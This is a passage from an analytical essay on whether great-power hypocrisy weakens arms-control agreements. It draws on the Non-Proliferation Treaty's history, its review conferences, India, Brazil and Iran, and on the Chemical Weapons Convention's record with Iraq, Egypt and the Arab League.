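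The pledge was only one of the causes. The photographs would have shocked people without any treaty, and Senator John McCain, who led the effort in Congress, had been tortured as a prisoner of war. But because of the pledge, opponents of torture could ask the government to obey its own law, which is easier than persuading it to accept a new one.

Limits on drone strikes proved less durable. mts.kg's *The world will still regret Western hypocrisy*, a retelling of an essay by the international relations scholar Matias Spektor, credits lawyers and international organisations with pushing Washington to narrow its criteria for targets. In 2013 Obama required near certainty that a strike outside a war zone would kill no civilians. But this was only presidential policy, and Trump replaced it with looser rules in 2017. The two cases suggest that a correction lasts longer when legislators write it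 into law soon after the embarrassment.

### When a government drops the standard

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army promises an officer will spend at least ten minutes checking each proposed target, but this happens for only 70 per cent of targets. Critics correctly call the army hypocritical. It could end the hypocrisy by checking every target properly or by deleting the rule. If it deleted the rule, the share of targets properly checked might fall to 20 per cent. The army would then be consistent, but more civilians would die, and critics could no longer quote the rule against it.

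Several commentators think the United States has recently given up the pretence of following international rules. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that Western countries had known the "rules-based" order was hypocritical and had "participated in the rituals" anyway. Spektor (2026), in *The World Will Come to Miss Western Hypocrisy*, responds that the pretence was useful, because a great power that has to justify itself gives weaker countries a language in which to resist it. A Lowy Institute commentary compares the invasion of Iraq in 2003 with American conduct in January 2026, when US forces seized Maduro in Venezuela. In 2003 Washington built an elaborate case about weapons, UN resolutions and liberation. Much of that case was false, but by making it Washington acknowledged that American power needed some justification. The commentator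 thinks Washington has now abandoned even the pretence of one. Traub, in *Zero-Sum Nation*, writes that "hypocrisy is better than cynicism", because earlier presidents professed ideals to which others could hold them.

These writers have good evidence that American language has changed, but much weaker evidence that restraint has fallen as a result. Iraq is an awkward example for them, because the United States tried harder to justify that war, in which well over a hundred thousand people died, than the raid that seized Maduro, which killed far fewer. Testing their claim would require comparing similar operations, and there are too few. The repudiation is also incomplete, since American officials described the raid as law enforcement on the grounds that prosecutors in New York had indicted Maduro in 2020. The justification was thin, but critics could at least dispute it in legal terms.

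The dispute over Greenland suggests that a rule can survive when one powerful state rejects it. Trump said he would act on the island "whether they like it or not". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, answered that territorial integrity and sovereignty are fundamental principles of international law. Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning, a novel claim changes the law only if other states come to share it, and European governments did not share Trump's.

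Others doubt that anything valuable has been lost. The China-US Focus commentary *Trump Merely Revealed the Hypocritical Façade of the “Rules-based International Order”* (2026) argues that Washington and its allies had long ignored international law while enforcing it against adversaries. Borosage (2026), in *The “Rules-Based Order” Is Gone. Let's Not Bring It Back*, wants to replace that order with something completely different. They are right that the old rules were selective, but the American ban on cruel treatment grew out of the same order, and it protected real prisoners.

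For weapons, the worry about repudiation seems to me a reasonable one but still mostly a prediction.

### Two objections

A pledge may be empty from the start. In 2005 all UN members accepted a responsibility to protect populations from genocide and other mass atrocities. Millar cites it as a commitment that still exists on paper, although governments have failed to invoke it in many cases of mass killing. An empty pledge may even do harm if it takes the place of a binding rule, because a government can sign it and tell campaigners that the problem is being dealt with.

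Non-binding pledges do not always block binding rules, though nobody can say how many treaties they have delayed. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not binding, but it led to two binding covenants, which came into force in 1976. A 1963 declaration on outer space preceded the treaty of 1967. The Nicaragua case also shows that judges may later treat a non-binding text as evidence of what a state accepted. Some governments now guard against this, as Türkiye in effect did when it put on record that the 2026 elements on autonomous weapons created no new legal obligations. Vague wording, such as the undefined "responsible" in existing pledges, prevents such use from the start.

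Millar objects that a charge of hypocrisy criticises inconsistency and leaves the violence unexamined. She quotes a 1954 letter to the New York Times whose writer attacked the Soviet Union for ratifying the convention against genocide while persecuting its own peoples. The writer objected to the ratification, which was the one thing the Soviet government had done right and which the United States did not do until 1988. In the quarrel before the American Revolution, the British Crown criticised the colonists for keeping slaves, and the colonists pointed out that Britain had not outlawed the slave trade. Both criticisms were fair, but neither side was arguing that slavery was wrong.

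She also warns that the charge of hypocrisy works well against people who want deep change, because they still have to live in the world as it is. Climate activists, for instance, use fossil fuels. In arms diplomacy, a small state that campaigns for a ban on autonomous drones while buying some to deter its neighbour would be easy to accuse of it.

Defenders of the charge of hypocrisy can answer that critics may point out inconsistency and challenge the injustice at the same time. Someone who accuses an army of breaking its promise to check each target has to show which targets it failed to check and who died, so the charge leads directly to the violence. This reply works only when the pledge concerns the harm itself. An accusation about a broken procedure, such as a missed reporting deadline, can easily remain an argument about paperwork. Millar wants critics to keep the charge but combine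 it with a direct challenge to the injustice.

### Where the three views part

The three views disagree about facts and about what governments should do.

| Point in dispute | Hypocrisy weakens agreements | Security interests decide | Imperfect promises build norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What other governments learn when a sponsor breaks its own pledge | Its next promise is worth less | Little; they watch its forces | The rule still applies, if the sponsor makes excuses and others object |
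| Whether public justifications affect later conduct | Yes, mainly because exposed ones cost trust and support | Rarely; the decision comes first | Yes, within limits |
| Whether better conduct by the sponsor would bring in more states | Yes, some | Only if it also made the sponsor less dangerous | Yes, but slowly |
| Whether a pledge without inspections is worth having | Only if its sponsors keep it | Seldom, if the weapon is valuable | Often, if it is specific enough to break |
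| Whether open refusal is worse than hypocrisy | Both do damage | It makes little difference | Yes, much worse |

Polansky, who leans towards the security view, doubts that other states would accept the same outcomes, which they consider unjust, if Washington were less hypocritical about them. Anyone who thinks hypocrisy weakens agreements has to argue that at least a few states would.

The disagreement matters most to a government that wants to sign a declaration on targeting software but expects its army to fall short sometimes. If hypocrisy weakens agreements, the government should wait or commit only to what its army can already do. If security interests determine how states behave, signing matters little and its diplomats should focus on inspections. If imperfectly kept promises build norms, it should sign now, in words clear enough for its critics to quote.

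## Nuclear weapons: unequal rules and who kept them

Since 1970 critics have accused the five recognised nuclear powers of breaking one sentence of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Most governments share this complaint, which is older and better documented than any complaint about military AI. If perceived hypocrisy damages agreements, the damage should be visible in the NPT's record.

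### What each side promised

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The other members forgo nuclear weapons and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that uranium and plutonium stay in civilian use. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise about disarmament.

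That promise is Article VI, in which every member "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Scheinman notes that the American and Soviet drafts had no such clause. States without the weapons insisted on it but did not get a deadline, a list of steps or any way to check compliance.

Lawyers disagree about what the treaty requires of the five nuclear-weapon states. Most members without nuclear weapons think the five must achieve disarmament, and in a 1996 advisory opinion the International Court of Justice agreed that they must bring negotiations to a conclusion. Others, including Ford, read the disarmament clause as an aspiration and treat non-proliferation as the treaty's main purpose. On that reading, the five violate the clause only if they refuse to negotiate or negotiate in bad faith.

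Even by the weaker standard, their present record is poor. The last American-Russian limits, under the New START treaty, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and ended on 5 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that this left the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states are now negotiating any. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, thinks none of the five can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. The charge of noncompliance was weaker in 1991, when Washington and Moscow had just agreed to very large cuts.

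### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India helped negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to join it. Its officials objected to a rule that let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else, and by the 1990s they were calling this "nuclear apartheid". Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, used the phrase in the title of a 1998 essay defending India's nuclear tests that May. Singh argued that if the five thought nuclear weapons essential to their own security, they could hardly expect India to do without them.

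This is a complaint about an unequal rule, and India broke no promise by rejecting the treaty. But Vajpayee gave a different reason in a private letter to President Clinton on the day of the first tests, which leaked to the New York Times. He cited China, a nuclear power that had invaded India in 1962, and Pakistan, which had received Chinese help. The security view predicts that a government would cite security in private while making a moral argument in public.

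The grievance did matter in the negotiations over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. India refused to sign it in 1996, partly because the nuclear powers would not accept a timetable for disarmament. India's refusal keeps the treaty from entering into force, but so does the lack of current ratifications by China, Russia and the United States.

### The promises of 1995

The NPT originally had a 25-year term, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it and for how long. This was the best chance to bargain that states without nuclear weapons ever had, because by granting only short extensions they could have threatened every few years to let the treaty lapse. The United States campaigned for an indefinite extension and won it without a vote.

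It won partly by making new promises. The nuclear powers agreed to conclude a test ban by 1996 and to pursue "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce their arsenals. Arab governments, led by Egypt, also wanted action on Israel, which has never joined the NPT and which almost everyone believes has nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and Russia therefore sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

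Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but the resolution has not produced the zone it called for. In 2010 the members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it never met. In 2015 the United States rejected a final text that would have set a new deadline for one. Egypt also cites Israel's nuclear weapons as its reason for staying out of the ban on chemical arms.

The Arab governments had agreed to a permanent extension in return for a promise of future effort. Once the extension was final, they had little left to bargain with except their cooperation on other matters.

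### The exemption for India

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, exempted India from its rule that members sell reactors and fuel only to countries that open all their nuclear sites to inspection. The group had applied the rule since 1992, and the NPT's members had endorsed it in 1995. The United States had organised the group after India's first nuclear test in 1974, which used material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States also urged the exemption, which let India buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and its uninspected military sites.

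A state that had refused to give up the bomb could now buy nuclear technology on much the same terms as one that had given it up. Meanwhile, the United States was pressing Iran to stop enriching uranium. Farrell and Finnemore pointed out this double standard. It was arguably also hypocrisy, since the suppliers had themselves endorsed the condition in 1995.

The American government could defend the exemption on the grounds that India opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection, which it probably would not have done otherwise, and repeated its pledge not to test. China soon went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, which was also outside the NPT, claiming that an older contract covered them. No NPT member cited the exemption as a reason to leave the treaty or build a bomb, though it made one benefit of membership less exclusive.

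### Staying in and building a second treaty

The NPT had 191 parties in May 2026, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. It did so in 2003, after being caught cheating on its obligations, and blamed American threats.

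No government has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty over Article VI, probably out of self-interest. A country that has forgone nuclear weapons benefits from the treaty mainly because its neighbours have forgone them too. If Indonesia left to protest against American warheads, it would worry Australia and Malaysia much more than the United States.

Governments that were tired of waiting negotiated another treaty at the UN General Assembly, where the nuclear powers could not block it. In July 2017 they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. Its members may not develop, test, make or possess nuclear weapons, or "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). The same rules apply to every member, which removes the inequality that India complained about, but India has not joined this treaty either.

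None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, nor had any country that relied on American nuclear protection when Scheinman wrote. He thinks supporters hope to make the weapons illegitimate over time, as campaigners did with landmines. By December 2026 the treaty had 101 signatories and parties, according to a campaigners' statement in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). Some of these states had signed but not ratified. The treaty's first review conference closed that month. Members agreed on a declaration and on help for communities harmed by nuclear tests, but postponed a trust fund to pay for that help, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

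Almost all members of the ban treaty also belong to the NPT, so the new treaty has not drawn members away from the old one. It did give unhappy governments another place to direct their effort. Critics also complained that its drafters had missed a chance to require the strictest form of inspection, which some of the most dissatisfied countries had refused.

### Brazil and the stricter inspections

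After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme partly at sites it had never declared. IAEA members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. By late 2021, 137 states had concluded one.

In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil ruled out any additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. This position comes close to saying directly that hypocrisy weakens agreements, and Brazil took it despite having no nuclear-armed neighbour and a constitution that allows only peaceful nuclear activity.

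Brazil also has nuclear secrets to protect, though probably not a bomb program. In 2004 it put up panels to keep inspectors from seeing the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it was protecting commercial technology. It is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine. If the government wants to keep its designs private, it would have a reason to refuse the Additional Protocol even if every country gave up its nuclear weapons.

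Since 1998 Brazil has campaigned for disarmament alongside Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa in the New Agenda Coalition. All six make the same complaint about Article VI, but only Brazil and Egypt refused the protocol. Brazil wants to protect its centrifuges and Egypt objects to Israel's position, so the shared grievance seems to lead to refusal only where a government has another reason. Six countries are too few to prove this, and Brazil might still have signed if the nuclear powers had given it less to complain about.

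The clearest damage is to the rules for states without nuclear weapons. Scheinman otherwise sees little sign that disarmament affects proliferation, but he finds that these states withhold support for tighter rules to gain leverage. As a result, he writes, members have argued for years without agreeing to make the protocol compulsory, discourage abuse of the withdrawal clause or limit the spread of enrichment technology. Some of these governments may be bargaining more than protesting. If so, they would presumably drop their opposition in return for large enough concessions, but the nuclear powers have never offered enough to test this.

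### Votes against Iran

Enforcement depends on governments that have no quarrel with the violator. In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Egypt voted in favour, but only after insisting that the resolution mention a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States disliked the sentence because it alluded to Israel, but eventually accepted it, so the double standard over Israel led to a concession on the resolution's wording.

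Security Council sanctions on Iran faced more resistance in 2010. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had argued that the nuclear powers needed to disarm if they wanted the moral authority to make demands of Iran. That June, Brazil and Turkey voted against a new round. They had just negotiated their own deal with Iran and thought sanctions would wreck it. That concern is enough to explain their votes. The resolution passed by 12 votes to 2, with one abstention.

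A bipartisan American commission warned in 2009 that other countries might not support non-proliferation if the nuclear powers took no further steps toward disarmament. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has cited that warning in support of further American cuts. But the biggest recent loss of support has come from Russia and China, which benefit from the unequal rules. The Quincy Institute wrote in January 2026 that they now obstruct sanctions they once backed. Because both countries have nuclear weapons themselves, rivalry with the United States explains this better than anger that the nuclear powers have kept their weapons.

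### Knopf's five routes

These cases show how hard it is to isolate the effect of a broken promise. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) tried to clarify the debate by listing every reason why disarmament might or might not help stop the spread of nuclear weapons, sorted into five groups. A nuclear power's behaviour could have a direct effect, by leading another state to seek the bomb, or an indirect one, if resentful states stop helping to enforce the rules and so make it easier for a third country to build one.

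Sceptics say that states seek nuclear weapons for security against regional rivals, so the conduct of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty is irrelevant. Knopf answers that the regional rival may be one of the five, as China is for India.

Institutions matter because the NPT is a bargain, and members that feel unfairly treated may refuse to take on more obligations, as Brazil does in its defence strategy. Norms are the third route, since each government that treats nuclear weapons as normal and useful makes it a little harder to condemn the next one that wants them.

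Domestic politics can work for or against joining a treaty. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but took six years to ratify it, partly because hawks in the ruling party wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. A renewed American promise to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, helped reassure them, so the American arsenal helped bring Japan into the treaty.

The last route is psychology. Knopf points to research showing that people react strongly to unfair treatment and may withhold cooperation even when doing so hurts them. In the ultimatum game, the standard laboratory example, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject offers below about a quarter of the total. A government might similarly refuse to strengthen inspections that would make it safer because it resents those asking.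 Knopf considers this concern for fairness, which combines norms and psychology, the strongest reason to expect a link.

Some critics fear that disarmament would make proliferation worse, because allies that lost American nuclear protection might build their own bombs. The Arms Control Association has counted 31 countries under that protection. In earlier research, Knopf found that allies judge an American guarantee by the quality of the relationship, the extent of military cooperation and whether the United States consults them, and pay little attention to the number of warheads.

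Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for non-proliferation, probably by a modest amount. The list is useful, but the conclusion is less secure than it looks. Showing that each sceptical argument fails in some cases establishes that a link can exist, but not how large it is. Only evidence about what governments did could settle that.

### Why warheads may be the wrong thing to count

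Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, compared the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with whether other countries explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive nuclear help to others, and how they voted on non-proliferation in the Security Council. He found no evidence of a relationship with any of these. The result held when he used other measures of the arsenal and when he analysed subsets of the data. He concludes that security, economics and politics explain these decisions and that American nuclear policy adds little to the explanation.

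This is the best statistical evidence for the security view, and it counts against the expectation that American cuts would produce quick results. But the design has some weaknesses. The American arsenal has one size in any year, so 67 years of data give only 67 values, and most of the long decline came as the Cold War was ending and much else was changing. Only ten countries have ever built a bomb, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. Opposite effects could also cancel out, if a large American arsenal made Iran want the bomb more and Japan want it less. The voting test covers only the fifteen members of the Security Council at any time, five of which are the nuclear powers themselves, while most of the countries that feel cheated are not on the Council.

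The more basic objection concerns what Kroenig measured. American officials like to cite totals, as when David Trachtenberg, then a senior Pentagon official, said in 2019 remarks published by the Department of War that the stockpile had fallen by more than 85 per cent from its Cold War peak. Knopf argues in a later policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, that states without nuclear weapons judge good faith not by totals but by decisions suggesting that the owners mean to give the weapons up eventually.

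Suppose one government cuts its stockpile from 10,000 warheads to 4,000 by scrapping old ones, while ordering submarines designed to carry the rest until the 2080s. Another keeps 200 warheads but ratifies the test ban and stops making bomb material. By warhead count, the first has done far more to disarm. A sceptical diplomat would say it has only scrapped old weapons from an arsenal it intends to keep, while the second has given up options that would be hard to recover.

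The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on a better measure of good faith in 2000, when the nuclear powers accepted thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. These included bringing the test ban into force, negotiating an end to the production of bomb material, and preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences. The United States Senate had already rejected the test ban in 1999, and President George W. Bush withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002. American warhead numbers fell sharply in the same decade, so a researcher who counted warheads instead of steps would record an improvement in good faith rather than a decline.

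Nobody seems to have repeated Kroenig's tests with a measure based on steps. This would be difficult because researchers would have to decide how much weight to give each step, and critics could accuse them of choosing weights to get the answer they wanted. Governments that say they care about policy more than totals may also be changing their standard to avoid being satisfied, since there is always another step that a nuclear power has not taken.

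### Whether the treaty itself restrains anyone

The NPT could still be working well despite the conduct of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes. Most research on its effect is hard to interpret because countries choose whether to join. Ireland joined and never built a bomb, but it was never going to build one, so its membership isn't evidence that the treaty works. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that 6 of 13 earlier statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

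Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, given its circumstances, and then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

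The matching is only as reliable as the data it uses. A government that secretly wants a bomb will hide this, so it may look the same in the data as one that does not. Researchers also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and with so few cases, reclassifying one or two can change a result. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that any hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. The CSIS essay calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but expresses doubt that anyone can settle the question with certainty.

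If the study's findings are roughly right, members mostly kept their promise while the nuclear powers were slow to keep theirs. This supports the view that imperfectly kept agreements can restrain states. The study does not show that the nuclear powers' conduct was harmless. Every member belonged to the treaty alongside the same five nuclear powers, so the comparison cannot show whether members would have behaved even better if those five had disarmed.

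In a 2022 article, the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow used data from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the treaty were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations in recent years. He argues that each member complies as long as others do, and judges from the treaty's record how far to trust them. The violations he studied seem to be mainly secret weapons programmes, which frighten neighbours as well as deceive them. His finding is therefore better evidence about trust between ordinary members than about resentment of the five recognised nuclear powers.

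### The conferences that could not agree

About every five years, the treaty's members meet to review it and try to agree on a final text by consensus. If hypocrisy damages negotiations, the record of these meetings should show it.

| Conference | Agreed text | Main dispute or concession |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Disarmament, settled by a compromise text |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament, especially a test ban |
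| 1985 | Yes | Test ban; the text recorded the disagreement |
| 1990 | No | Test ban |
| 1995 | Treaty extended, but no review text | Disarmament |
| 2000 | Yes | Nuclear powers accepted thirteen steps |
| 2005 | No | Whether the thirteen steps still applied; Iran |
| 2010 | Yes | A plan of 64 actions; a conference on the Middle East |
| 2015 | No | The Middle East conference |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
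| 2026 | No | Iran |

Complaints about disarmament were probably the main reason the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences of 1980 and 1990 failed, and they contributed to the failure in 2005. The three latest failures were about particular conflicts. The 2015 dispute centred on a double standard, because the United States was shielding Israel. In 2022 Russia alone blocked a text that the other members were ready to accept.

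The 2026 conference, which ended in New York on 22 May, had both kinds of trouble. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft forward for adoption because he saw that there was no consensus. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), which draws on interviews with diplomats, reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused it and also objected that drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

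Each side had a point. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Iran's complaint was partly whataboutism. But two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, had bombed the inspected sites of a treaty member without nuclear weapons, and the Americans wanted a text that criticised only Iran. The American delegate complained afterwards that other members had "bowed to a violator's demands". Perhaps more of them would have pressed Iran if the United States had not just attacked it, but Viet never tested the members' positions, so nobody knows how many.

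The nuclear powers' resistance on disarmament was separate from the deadlock over Iran and shaped the draft long before it. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five worked together to remove specific commitments while quarrelling about nearly everything else. The draft shrank from thirteen pages to eight. The United Nations record lists passages that were removed or weakened, including those on the urgency of disarmament, criticism of new and larger arsenals, a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. A reference to human control over nuclear weapons was also removed. Instead of negotiations, the final draft called for "constructive dialogue" that might help with arms control later.

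The American delegate said the United States would have accepted the final draft. States without nuclear weapons disliked it, but Flatoff and Kimball report no sign that they were preparing to block it. So it was mainly the dispute over Iran that prevented agreement, although the nuclear powers' resistance had already weakened the text. If the five nuclear powers had behaved better on disarmament, the draft would have been stronger but would probably still have failed over Iran. Settling the Iran dispute might have led to agreement on a weak text, though Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that North Korea or the Ukrainian plant could have caused a breakdown instead.

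The members without nuclear weapons did win one argument, when the United States tried to remove language supporting the test ban and a large majority kept it in. They spent their effort defending a policy commitment, which fits Knopf's claim that they care more about such commitments than about weapon totals.

The agreement reached at the 1985 conference is hard to reconcile with the view that hypocrisy caused these failures. Arsenals were then close to their Cold War peak, and four years earlier Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under international inspection. The five nuclear powers were further from keeping their disarmament promise than at almost any time since. According to Chatham House, the members still agreed on a text because the United States and the Soviet Union put their differences aside and worked for one.

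There was no such cooperation in 2026, even on procedure. Under the draft, the nuclear powers would have discussed their national reports with the other members in person at the next conference, in 2031. The United States proposed saving the paragraphs on the review process by adopting them as a separate decision, and Japan supported the proposal. Russia and China refused to separate one part from the package, and the proposal failed too.

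## Chemical weapons: selective outrage and missed deadlines

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has no privileged members like the five recognised nuclear powers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of poison gas in war but let armies stockpile it. The CWC, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, forbids every member to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons. Members with stockpiles had to destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. India, which had denounced "nuclear apartheid", joined at the start, declared a stockpile and finished destroying it in 2009.

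India's choice suggests that governments accept equal rules more readily than unequal ones, though chemical weapons mattered far less to India's security than nuclear weapons did. But governments can enforce an equal rule selectively or break it, and critics say both have happened with the ban on chemical weapons.

### Iraq's gas attacks and what Iran learned

Iraq joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931, but it used chemical weapons against Iranian troops from 1983 until the war ended in 1988. According to a Wilson Center history, Iraq warned the "invaders" in a February 1984 press release that "for every harmful insect there is an insecticide". When foreigners objected, Iraqi officials usually claimed that Iran had used gas first.

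United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iranian soldiers had suffered gas attacks, but Iraq faced almost no consequences, and the United States continued to support it. On 16 March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian and Kurdish fighters had just taken. Human Rights Watch recorded more than 3,200 immediate deaths, according to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article reposted by Global Human Rights (2013). *An Inconvenient Truth*, The Nation's review of a book by Joost Hiltermann of the International Crisis Group, reports that within a week American diplomats were spreading the false claim that Iranian gas had killed the townspeople. The Security Council then passed a resolution that urged both sides not to use gas, without singling out Iraq.

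Hiltermann argues that Iraq took the lack of clear condemnation as tacit approval to expand its chemical programme, and *A Poisonous Affair* (Middle East Quarterly, 2008) agrees. He may well be right, since Iraq gassed more Kurdish villages later that year. But Saddam Hussein had been using gas for five years by then and thought it helped him, so he might have ignored a firmer resolution too.

The evidence about Iran is more direct. Replying to the United States in 2003, an Iranian delegate told other CWC members that Iran had acquired a chemical capability late in the war "due to the lack of reaction by the international community" (Iran Watch, 2003). The delegate said Iran never used it and dismantled it after the ceasefire. Historians still debate whether Iran used gas on a small scale, according to another Wilson Center article.

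Iran's soldiers were dying of gas, which gave it a military reason to want chemical weapons whatever other governments said, so the delegate's explanation was partly an excuse. But if the Security Council had punished Iraq, Iran would have had less need to deter it alone. Selective enforcement of a ban makes the victims of attacks less safe, and they arm themselves for that reason, so the double standard and the security motive are hard to separate here.

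Iran might reasonably have distrusted the next chemical treaty, but it ratified the CWC in 1997. Mills (2002), in *Preventing Chemical Warfare and Terrorism*, suggests that Iran wanted the help the treaty promises to members attacked with chemical weapons, and that it wanted inspectors to back its claim to have given up its own, which might ease sanctions. A country that has suffered from a weapon can want a ban on it more than most countries do, even if it resents the treaty's other members.

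The grievance affected how Iran joined. In its ratification statement, excerpted in Iran Watch's *Iran's Statement Upon Ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention (Excerpts)*, Iran reserved the right to withdraw if members did not receive equal treatment, but it has never used that right. According to the article that Global Human Rights reposted, the world's denial of Iraq's attacks is central to Iran's defiance over uranium enrichment. Iranian leaders cite the gas attacks when they argue that their country can rely only on itself. But Iran also had hostile relations with two nuclear-armed states, Israel and the United States, and nobody can say how much the memory of the war contributed to its defiance.

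### Egypt's condition

Egypt helped negotiate the CWC and took part in trial inspections in 1990, but it refused to sign. Since 1993 it has said that it will join only after Israel joins the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It complains that the governments that press Arab states to give up chemical weapons apply a double standard by tolerating nuclear weapons in Israel.

Egypt wanted the whole Arab world to take the same position. At a conference in Paris in January 1989 it threatened a united Arab boycott of the future treaty, and the Arab League formally adopted the link after negotiators finished the text in 1992, according to IEMed, a Mediterranean research institute in Barcelona. The boycott collapsed almost as soon as the treaty took effect. The table leaves out Palestine, which joined the CWC in 2018, and counts the League's other 21 member states.

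| Joined the CWC | Arab League states | Total inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Algeria, Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Tunisia | 9 |
| 1998–2000 | Mauritania, Sudan, United Arab Emirates, Yemen | 13 |
| 2004–2009 | Libya, Comoros, Djibouti, Lebanon, Iraq | 18 |
| 2013 | Somalia, Syria | 20 |
| Still outside | Egypt | |

Trade was one reason for the early defections. After April 2000, CWC members could no longer trade certain chemicals with non-members. They were also considering a ban on exporting to non-members a much larger group of chemicals, which companies use in fertilisers, oil refining and construction. Mills writes that the Gulf states, far from the Arab-Israeli conflict, put their economies ahead of Arab unity. Jordan was closer to the conflict, but it had never tried to build chemical weapons and wanted help if a neighbour used them. Few if any of the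 early joiners had an arsenal to give up.

In 2002 eight states still upheld the link, and Mills lists four of them as confirmed or suspected owners of chemical weapons: Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Three of the four later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention even though Israel had still not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their reasons had nothing to do with Israel's nuclear weapons. Libya gave up its weapons programmes to end its isolation, and Iraq joined under the government that followed the American invasion. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus.

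This case is close to the test that compares governments with the same grievance but different interests. All 21 states objected to Israel's nuclear weapons, and the first to stop linking that objection to the Chemical Weapons Convention were mostly those with the least to lose by joining it. This supports the view that interests decide whether states join, if trade counts as an interest along with security.

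Egypt may also have mixed motives. It joined the Geneva Protocol in 1928, yet its forces used mustard gas and phosgene in Yemen between 1963 and 1967. NTI's *Egypt Chemical Overview* gives a conservative estimate of about 1,500 dead. Egypt denies having chemical weapons now, and the public evidence is inconclusive. If it has none, staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention does it little economic harm, because its chemical industry sells mainly at home, and gives it a bargaining chip in talks on a Middle East free of such weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members called for in 1995.

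The argument that Arab states needed chemical weapons to offset Israel's nuclear weapons is weaker than it sounds. Every Arab government that used chemical weapons used them against other Arabs or Muslims, as IEMed points out, and only Syria's arsenal could plausibly have deterred Israel. Still, Egypt's refusal to join the CWC gives Israel another reason to delay ratifying it. Israel signed in 1993 but has never ratified, citing regional concerns.

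### The missed deadline

The CWC gave members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. The other members could grant an extension, but "in no case" beyond fifteen years, so the final deadline was 29 April 2012. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, and neither finished in time.

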